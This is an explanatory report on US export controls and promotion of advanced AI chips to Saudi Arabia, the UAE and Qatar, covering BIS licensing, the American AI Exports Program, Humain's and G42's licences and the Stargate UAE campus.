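# The US–Saudi AI Partnership and American AI Exports to the Gulf

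## How the United States controls and promotes AI exports

The US–Saudi AI partnership is one of several arrangements, made since May 2025, through which the United States sells advanced AI technology to the oil and gas states of the Persian Gulf. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar are building large data centres and want American processors for them. Until 2025 the US government treated such sales mainly as a security risk. It now promotes them, but large sales still need its permission.

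In these deals, the United States gives up some control over where a scarce technology is located and who uses it. In return, it expects revenue for American firms, Gulf investment in the US economy, and Gulf customers who rely on American suppliers instead of Chinese ones. How good this trade is depends heavily on the conditions that export law attaches to each sale.

### Chips, licences and country groups

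An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to train or run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones. Data centres hold tens of thousands of them, and "compute" is the usual word for the capacity they provide. People often measure compute by the electrical power a data centre draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls the export of these chips. Whether a sale needs an export licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A licence permits a particular sale, and BIS can attach conditions on security, use and reporting. The rules still apply after the first sale, so a foreign owner may also need permission to resell a chip abroad or, sometimes, to transfer it to another company in the same country.

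BIS assesses chips using a score called total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Chips that score at least 4,800 are controlled, as are some lower-scoring chips that pack their performance into a small area. Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 4,992 (312 × 16), just over the threshold. The chips that Gulf buyers want today score far above it.

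BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Group D:4 lists countries that raise concerns about missile technology. BIS first imposed its AI chip controls on China, in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more country groups, including D:4, which then included Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar. From then on, American companies needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to the Gulf. The main worry was diversion, meaning the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that BIS had not approved.

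### The AI Diffusion Rule and what its withdrawal left in place

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide, three-tier licensing framework, according to Kharon, a research firm that covers sanctions and export controls. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy AI chips more or less freely, while countries under arms embargo could buy almost none. All other countries, including the Gulf states, faced a default cap of 790 million units of total processing performance each through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but companies that passed a security vetting could get separate, higher limits.

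The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. According to the law firm O'Melveny's summary, BIS's reasons were that industry saw the restrictions as suppressing innovation and impeding access to foreign markets, and that the restrictions were hampering American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. BIS formally removed the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it noted that nobody had ever enforced the rule.

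Rescinding the Diffusion Rule removed its caps but left the 2023 licence requirement in place. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported on 13 May 2025 that the Trump administration had lifted restrictions on sales of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, and that this had made possible the deals announced that day for Humain, the AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. But the U.S. Department of Commerce was still deciding whether to allow the exports six months later, when it authorised Humain and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

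Without the Diffusion Rule, Washington has more discretion over chip exports because it can set terms for each deal. The rule would have given a Gulf state a small, known allowance without bargaining. Now there is no ceiling, but no state is entitled to any chips. A GB300 does at least twice the work of an H100, so either of those two licences alone exceeds what the rule would have allowed a whole country by default through 2027.

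### Chinese companies outside China

The licence requirement depends on the buyer as well as the destination. A company needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever it takes delivery, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai counts as Chinese for this purpose. BIS issued guidance on such buyers in May 2026 and restated the requirement in the November 2026 rule.

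A Chinese company that could not import GB300s could still use them remotely by renting time on them in a data centre in another country. The November rule restricts this remote access. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS decides such applications case by case. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips are delivered must get a licence at that point. One that already had such a customer must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect if it wants to keep serving it. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, because it does not see the same threat in them.

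In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau described the aim as bringing controls on remote use into line with those on physical shipment. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that federal documents now use for artificial intelligence, following Executive Order 14434.)

The same rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. No Gulf state is on that list, but the remote-access control also applies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and it directly affects Gulf companies' plans to sell compute to customers abroad. BIS has also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse position in the export control system.

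### The July 2025 turn to promotion

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommendations to federal agencies. The plan recommended exporting the full range of American AI technology, from hardware to applications and standards, to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, on the grounds that countries that cannot buy from the United States will buy from its rivals.

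The plan also recommends tighter enforcement. The White House wanted the Commerce Department to work with the intelligence agencies on tracing diverted chips, and to check more often how buyers use chips in countries where diversion is likely. It also wanted agencies to explore location verification, which uses the chip itself to help show where it is. One proposed method times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip licensed for Riyadh had not ended up in Shenzhen, though it would not give the chip's exact location.

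The plan's export promotion and location checks depend on each other. Selling chips to more countries creates more places where they can go missing, and the case for selling widely is weaker if nobody can tell where the chips are. However, the president ordered the export promotion on the same day, while location checks remained something to explore.

### Executive Order 14320

President Trump's order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. The programme supports "full-stack" export packages, so called because each one has to cover every layer of an AI system:

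1. hardware and its surroundings: chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare the data that models use
3. AI models and systems
4. security and cybersecurity for those models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or software engineering

Under the order, "industry-led" consortia propose the packages. Each consortium must name the countries or regions it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help it wants. The Secretary of Commerce then chooses among the proposals, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the director of the White House science office.

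A chosen package becomes a "priority AI export package" and gets priority access to existing financing tools. These are direct loans and loan guarantees like those the Export-Import Bank makes; equity investment, co-financing, credit guarantees and political risk insurance, which the US International Development Finance Corporation provides; and technical assistance and feasibility studies. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency committee under the Secretary of State, coordinates these tools. The order came with no new money, and everything in it depends on funding from Congress.

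The order did not loosen any controls. Every proposal has to comply with export control law, the rules on American investment abroad, and BIS guidance on end users. A package for Saudi Arabia therefore needs the same chip licence as a Saudi sale outside the programme. The licence probably matters more to Gulf buyers than the financing, because states with sovereign wealth funds have little use for an American loan guarantee but can't get the licence elsewhere.

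### From the call for proposals to the first packages

The Commerce Department launched the programme in October 2025, at the end of the 90 days it was given, and began by issuing a request for information to ask companies how the packages and federal support should work. It did not invite applications until spring 2026. *Commerce Department Seeks Proposals for Full-Stack AI Export Packages* (Jamison, 2026) reported the new phase on 19 March, and companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June.

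The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms for the spring call, which was open only to pre-set consortia. A pre-set consortium is a standing team with a complete package and no particular customer. American officials put its package on a menu and offer it to foreign governments and companies. An on-demand consortium forms around one specific deal and, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page, has to cover only the layers that deal requires.

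An American company with no foreign parent must lead each consortium. Companies that are from a "country of concern", or majority-owned by such a country or its nationals, cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. The term currently means China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* by the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also barred. The rules for the hardware layer are a little less strict. Applicants must disclose any Chinese products in it, and the Department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 percent of its value is US content.

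In exceptional cases, a foreign company may be the largest supplier of the hardware layer or provide the AI models as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. In principle, Humain could be the largest hardware supplier in a Saudi package and G42 in an Emirati one, but neither could use the status to sell American-backed AI in Africa or Central Asia.

The benefits for a designated package are introductions to foreign officials, a place at programme events, priority review of linked licence applications, and referrals to the federal lenders. The International Trade Administration said that designation guarantees neither a licence nor financing, and BIS can still refuse an application after priority review.

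Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department had meant to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, which would have put the last decisions in late September. It named the first 33 packages on 16 November. One of them, from the software company Salesforce, consists of AI agents running on Salesforce's own cloud architecture, with its own models and those of other companies (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). By then the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, and on-demand applications were due to open on 30 November.

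The 33 designations do not necessarily represent sales, because a pre-set package can qualify without a buyer. The Department set no limit on the number of designations and used no fixed scoring formula, so any proposal it judged to be in the national interest would qualify. In June, *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had argued that the programme should work as economic statecraft rather than approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The call for proposals partly addresses this concern by requiring applicants to identify their foreign competitors in each target market and by giving them a stronger case where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. It is hard to tell from outside how much weight officials gave this when they picked the 33.

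### The Gulf deals took another route

Stan does not list the packages' target markets, so it is unclear how many of the 33, if any, are aimed at the Gulf. Even a package for the global market could go to a Gulf buyer. But the large Gulf deals came about separately, as their dates show.

The Gulf deals share the aims of the AI export programme, but no consortium competed for them and they did not go through the programme's selection process. Nvidia and AMD announced their chip deals with Humain in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, and the framework for the UAE's data-centre campus followed that week. Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which established the programme, ten weeks later. The Commerce Department approved the chips for G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025 (Soliman, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, 2026), more than four months before the programme accepted its first proposal.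 In July 2026 the Department eased controls on the UAE by changing the export rules themselves (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026).

The pattern continued after the first designations. A week later, on 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced an agreement with the government of Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal includes security requirements for physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, and BIS is to monitor compliance. The Department valued the exports at tens of billions of dollars and linked the deal to an economic partnership that Trump had agreed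 with Qatar in May 2025, but did not mention the exports programme.

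## The Saudi agreement of November 2025 and Humain

The Saudi arrangement began 18 months before Qatar's, but less is public about its terms. It is based on a very large investment pledge, an AI agreement that neither government appears to have published, and a chip licence with confidential conditions. Humain has announced far more computing capacity than it is known to have built.

### From Riyadh to Washington

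Trump visited Riyadh on 13 May 2025 and secured a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. He and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman also signed a Strategic Economic Partnership, Gulf Industry reported. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the visit appears to count Saudi purchases as well as investments in the $600 billion, including nearly $142 billion of American weapons. It also puts Saudi direct investment in the United States at $9.5 billion in 2023, about a sixtieth of the pledge.

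Some of the larger civilian items concerned AI. DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, planned to invest $20 billion in AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States. DataVolt, Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber promised to invest a combined $80 billion in technology across both countries. Humain planned with Nvidia to build up to 500 MW of data centres in Saudi Arabia over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

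The chips did not follow, since Saudi buyers still needed licences and approvals came slowly, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) recounts. AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* mentions two common explanations for the delay: China's role in the region and resistance inside the US bureaucracy. Humain tried to address the concerns about China's role. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October that he had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise that Humain would not buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei (Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025)).

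The crown prince went to Washington on 18 November 2025 and raised the investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. Saudi Arabia seems unlikely to find that much money soon. Its annual output is about $1.25 trillion, and its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), manages about $1 trillion and was already cutting some foreign holdings to pay for projects at home. A Middle East Institute analysis concluded that meeting the pledge might take decades. The crown prince also said that Saudi Arabia would spend $50 billion on chips "in the short term".

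### What the two governments agreed

On the day of the visit, the White House announced an AI "Memorandum of Understanding". The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025). It is unclear whether these are two documents or two names for the same document.

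The ministers' joint statement, which Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement* reproduces, puts five things within the partnership:

- the supply of advanced semiconductors
- the development of AI applications
- the building of advanced AI infrastructure
- the building of "national capabilities", which presumably includes skills
- more high-value investment between the two countries

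Saudi Arabia contributes land, energy and a location from which data centres can serve customers at home, in the region and worldwide, and the United States contributes technology. *Saudi Arabia, US forge AI strategic partnership* (Gad, 2025) reported that the Saudi communications ministry also expected joint research and the transfer of knowledge.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the November visit promised the kingdom access to "world-leading American systems" while protecting US technology from foreign influence. The joint statement contains no specifics about that protection, although it was the main American security concern.

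Neither account specifies the number of chips, a delivery date or a sum of money, or defines "foreign influence". When reporters asked for more details, the White House said none were available (Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025)). A memorandum of understanding normally records intentions without creating legal obligations. That is probably true of this one, but nobody can confirm it without the text. The unpublished terms may be more specific. People familiar with the US agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE told Hawkins that the agreements include terms to keep sensitive technology from reaching adversaries (*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*).

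Even a binding promise of chips would not have replaced an export licence, and the Commerce Department handled that separately.

### The licences for Humain and G42

The Commerce Department approved the chips for Humain and G42 on the same day as the signing. Each approval covers "the equivalent of" 35,000 GB300s, so it limits computing power, and a company could presumably buy a mix of other chips within that limit. Business Recorder carried an estimate that 35,000 Blackwells, the chip generation that includes the GB300, would cost about $1 billion. That is about 2% of what the crown prince had said he would spend.

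Amin wrote that Humain had received "the full export control approvals" for Nvidia's latest chips (Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*). The approvals more than covered the 18,000-chip supercomputer announced in May but fell well short of what both companies wanted. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security. AGSI wondered whether the governments had privately agreed on a longer schedule, or whether Washington had kept the first allotment small to preserve its leverage. No such schedule is public, whereas the Commerce Department gave Qatar a figure running through 2028.

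Both licences depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The U.S. Department of Commerce added only that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about them and would monitor compliance continuously. This wording suggests that some details were not yet settled when it announced the approvals. Hawkins's sources declined to describe the conditions.

According to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*, the US–Saudi talks covered where Humain would store the chips, who could have access to them, which network they would join, and how Washington could oversee their operation. The United States ruled out Chinese equipment in the data centres. Saudi Arabia accepted safeguards but rejected any arrangement it thought would compromise its technological sovereignty. This account calls for some caution because it puts the number of approved chips at about 18,000, roughly half the Commerce Department's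 figure.

G42 planned to run its chips under a compliance framework it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. According to Middle East AI News, G42 developed the framework and the US government approved it. Humain has not publicised an equivalent.

In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman asked the Commerce Department to publish the requirements and set a timeline for delivery after approval. He argued that chipmakers and data-centre operators cannot invest at scale without knowing the rules, and that chips lose much of their value during delays. Publishing the requirements would also let outsiders judge whether they are as rigorous as the Department described.

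### How much computing 35,000 chips provide

Just Security equates 35,000 GB300s with a 100 MW data centre. Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 72 chips and draws roughly 130 to 140 kW, so 35,000 chips would fill about 486 racks and draw 63 to 68 MW in total.

That is close to Soliman's ratio of about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts per chip, at which the licence's 35,000 chips would need 70 MW. Humain's plans imply a little more. In October 2026 it allotted 14 MW to about 6,000 B300s, which are closely related to the GB300, and at that rate 35,000 chips would need 82 MW. The rest of the 100 MW is probably for other equipment on the site, such as storage, extra networking and cooling, which takes a lot of power in the Gulf. So 100 MW is a reasonable round figure for a whole site but too high for the chips alone.

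If the chips licensed to G42 need 100 MW, they would use 10% of the capacity of Stargate UAE, the 1 GW data centre G42 is building with OpenAI and others, and 2% of the capacity of the 5 GW campus around it. Soliman's ratio gives shares of 7% and 1.4%.

Humain's export licence covers about 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips that the company announced on the same day. It covers a somewhat larger share of the chips that need a licence, because Humain planned to put some of the 600,000 in the United States, where they don't need one.

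### What Humain has announced and what is running

Humain made several announcements during the crown prince's visit, including the one about the 600,000 chips. The table draws on Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington*, The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, Business Recorder and AGSI.

| Partner | Plan in November 2025 | Capacity |
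|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the US | 500 MW for one project |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | Data centres in Saudi Arabia | 500 MW for one site |
| AMD and Cisco | Joint venture for AI infrastructure | 100 MW at first, up to 1 GW by 2030 |
| Luma AI, which makes video models | "Halo" computing cluster | 2 GW |
| Qualcomm and Adobe | Engineering hub, and Arabic content made with Humain's Allam model | None given |
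| Amazon Web Services | "AI Zone" in Riyadh | None given |

These figures cannot be added up, because the xAI, AMD and Luma plans alone come to 3.5 GW, more than the 3 GW that Humain is targeting for all its data centres in 2030. Some of the plans must overlap, run past 2030 or depend on conditions that Humain has not yet met. The two 500 MW entries may be the same project, since xAI would need chips from a supplier.

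There is much less evidence of delivery. According to Just Security, Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, a month after the licence, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. The number delivered is not public. On 31 August 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). This is the clearest public sign that Humain is using American AI chips to serve paying customers, though it is unclear how much of the venture's first 100 MW they account for. Amazon's cloud project was due to launch before the end of 2026 (Combs, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, 2026).

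Humain and DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). The cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that first phase (Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*).

In October 2026 Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. Installation of the first 14 MW, using B300 chips, was due to start before the end of the year. The other 70 MW, about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips, is planned for mid-2027 and still depends on final agreements. Humain did not say whether the expansion counts towards its earlier targets. If it does, it covers less than 5% of the 600,000-chip target.

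More than half of the new capacity, 50 MW, is for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Humain's own cloud service gets 20 MW of the Vera Rubin chips. In this project, Humain mainly rents out data-center space with cheap energy. That may be good business, and Washington may prefer it because an American company would be using most of the chips. But it contributes less to the Saudi aim of building AI at home.

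The latest financing also suggests a gradual build-out. On 8 November 2026, Humain signed two loan agreements worth up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. Up to $293 million is for chips, enough for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW (Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026)). The chip loan would buy roughly 10,000 chips at about $28,600 each, the price implied by the Business Recorder estimate.

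The loans use just over half of a non-binding January 2026 framework for up to $1.2 billion to finance 250 MW. The state oil company Aramco has also taken a 49% stake in Humain, leaving the PIF with 51%, in a transaction that involves SAR 9.9 billion (about $2.6 billion) for future investments, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

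Licensing explains some of the gap between plans and deliveries, but probably not all of it. Nexithon Technologies reads the loans as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips, while Just Security sees signs of weaker demand. Saudi officials had begun to stress applications over training new models even before the war with Iran exposed Gulf data centres to attack. Humain's executives offered few specifics about their plans when they appeared on a Saudi podcast in May 2026. If Humain has not yet used up its first licence, a larger one would not have helped it much, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has because there is no public count of deliveries.

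### Saudi buyers still need licences

Saudi Arabia remains in country group D:4, so chip exports there still require a licence. After May 2025, BIS enforced its chip licensing only for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (Squire Patton Boggs, *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*). The November 2026 rule restored that requirement to the regulations (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

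The UAE left group D:4 in July 2026 under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), and its government and approved companies can now buy US AI chips without a licence. No other Middle Eastern state has that status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Just Security expected Saudi Arabia to seek the same status, but as of early December 2026 there was no public report that it had formally asked or that the US had agreed. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's support in the war with Iran and its position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East as reasons for the change, and Saudi Arabia cannot make the same trade argument.

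The remote-access control in the November 2026 rule also limits how much computing power Humain can sell to Chinese companies without a further licence. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or at most a few hundred GB300s, so a single large Chinese customer could take Humain over it. Humain already does business with one Chinese AI company, MiniMax, which it commissioned to develop an Arabic language model (TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026)). Amin's promise about Huawei equipment does not rule out such business.

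## The UAE, G42 and the Stargate UAE campus

The UAE has got more from Washington than Saudi Arabia has. Its government and its leading AI company, G42, can now buy American AI chips without a licence, although G42's approval expires in April 2027. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, so selling to the company is close to selling to the state. American officials worried for years about G42's ties to China.

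### G42's break with Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei used to supply servers and other equipment for G42's data centres. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out its purchases of Huawei hardware, Fortune (2023) reported.

In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 as part of a partnership that includes data centres in the UAE. G42 agreed to divest from Huawei to clear the way for the deal, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 went beyond its promise to stop buying Huawei equipment and removed what it already had. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would separate completely from China.

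### The May 2025 framework

On 15 May 2025, two days after his visit to Riyadh, Trump attended the unveiling of the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 was to build 5 GW of data centres on a 10-square-mile site and then operate them with American companies. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

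The campus builds on the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, an agreement between the two governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) explains that the location was chosen because nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. A signal in optical fibre travels that distance and back in about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most online services.

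The Commerce Department said that the UAE would take "stringent measures" against diversion and that the two governments would cooperate on checking customers' identities. It also said the campus's compute was reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for chips. American officials describe the investments as "matching", so Emirati money is supposed to build capacity in the United States alongside the capacity in Abu Dhabi.

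The number of chips is known only from press reports. Bloomberg's sources said the UAE might import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year through 2027, according to Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025). About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the UAE. Three full years at that rate would total 1.5 million chips, about 30 times the default allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule.

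In September 2025 G42 was still negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI over space on the campus, and none had signed, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). G42 also wanted chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. Buying from them would have made it less dependent on Nvidia but no less dependent on Washington, since all three are American.

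### Stargate UAE and its first 200 MW

Stargate UAE is the 1 GW first phase of the campus. It is named after Stargate, the joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build AI data centres in the United States. G42 is building the Abu Dhabi site through its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, Cisco provides networking and security, and SoftBank is a backer, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*.

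Reuters put the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that any of this capacity was running. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised the first 200 MW in 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala, said it would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 and that more than 5,000 workers were on site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026 the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that in late October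 G42 still gave no date within 2026.

On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with 0 MW in operation. It projected that the first two buildings, of 100 MW each, would start operating on 1 December. This projection is weak evidence that they did, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image dates from November 2025, before the war with Iran. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full 1 GW is January 2028.

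At Soliman's ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 200 MW of capacity needs about 100,000 GB300s, roughly three times as many as the Commerce Department licensed for G42 in November 2025. Until July 2026, filling even the first two buildings would have required another licence for G42 or chips licensed separately to an American partner.

### Why the chips moved slowly

Several parts of the US government had reservations. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The State Department hinted that it was still concerned about sending sensitive technology there, and members of Congress repeated warnings from the intelligence agencies about the UAE's relationship with China.

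While approvals stalled in autumn 2025, G42 stressed its security measures, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The Next Web reported that G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres in February 2026. These steps may have helped, but by July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then changed the rules for the whole country. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* sets out the new rules.

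First, BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:4 and D:3, the latter of which covers concerns about chemical and biological weapons, to A:5, the group for close allies. Approved Emirati buyers can now receive certain military items, satellites and industrial technology under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, without a separate licence for each sale.

Leaving group D:4 would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips in the UAE, but BIS kept it. For the most powerful chips, BIS relied on a worldwide requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule that was still in the regulations, according to the law firm Covington (2026). BIS had declined to enforce that requirement elsewhere.

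Finally, BIS exempted a list of buyers:

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | Yes |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | Not needed until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Not needed | Yes |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No |
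| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Needed | No |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, but intermediate distributors do not have to be. Other companies can ask to join, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

The exemption covers all subsidiaries of the American companies, but BIS named only three G42 entities: the parent company, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. Khazna, which is building Stargate UAE, is not on the list, so the chips presumably have to go to one of the named G42 companies or to an American partner.

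BIS expected only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### What the licences had controlled

The exemption does not cap purchases, and new shipments under it are not subject to the security and reporting conditions of G42's November 2025 licence. As Just Security pointed out, the limits on Chinese customers' remote access to chips in the UAE were also licence conditions, so they lapsed too. The worldwide remote-access rule of November 2026 has since closed part of that gap.

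Covington notes that sellers still need a licence to supply Chinese-owned buyers in the UAE. They also need one if they know that a Chinese company will use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These restrictions depend largely on what the seller knows about the buyer, whereas a licence lets BIS examine a sale beforehand and demand reports afterwards.

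Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the US decision to raise the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security, and disputed what he called "inaccurate" commentary on it (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

BIS justified the upgrade mainly by citing the military relationship between the two countries. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and the UAE had supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS also said the UAE has an effective export control system and noted that an American export control officer works there.

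The UAE also reaffirmed its May 2025 promise of matching investments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. The United States seems to have given up much of its bargaining power over the chips in return for loyalty the UAE had already shown, though the deadline for G42 preserves some of it.

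### G42's deadline

BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Otherwise, their approval expires and they have to apply for a new one. The rule does not define "U.S. company". Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42, which Just Security expects would give Washington more oversight of its operations.

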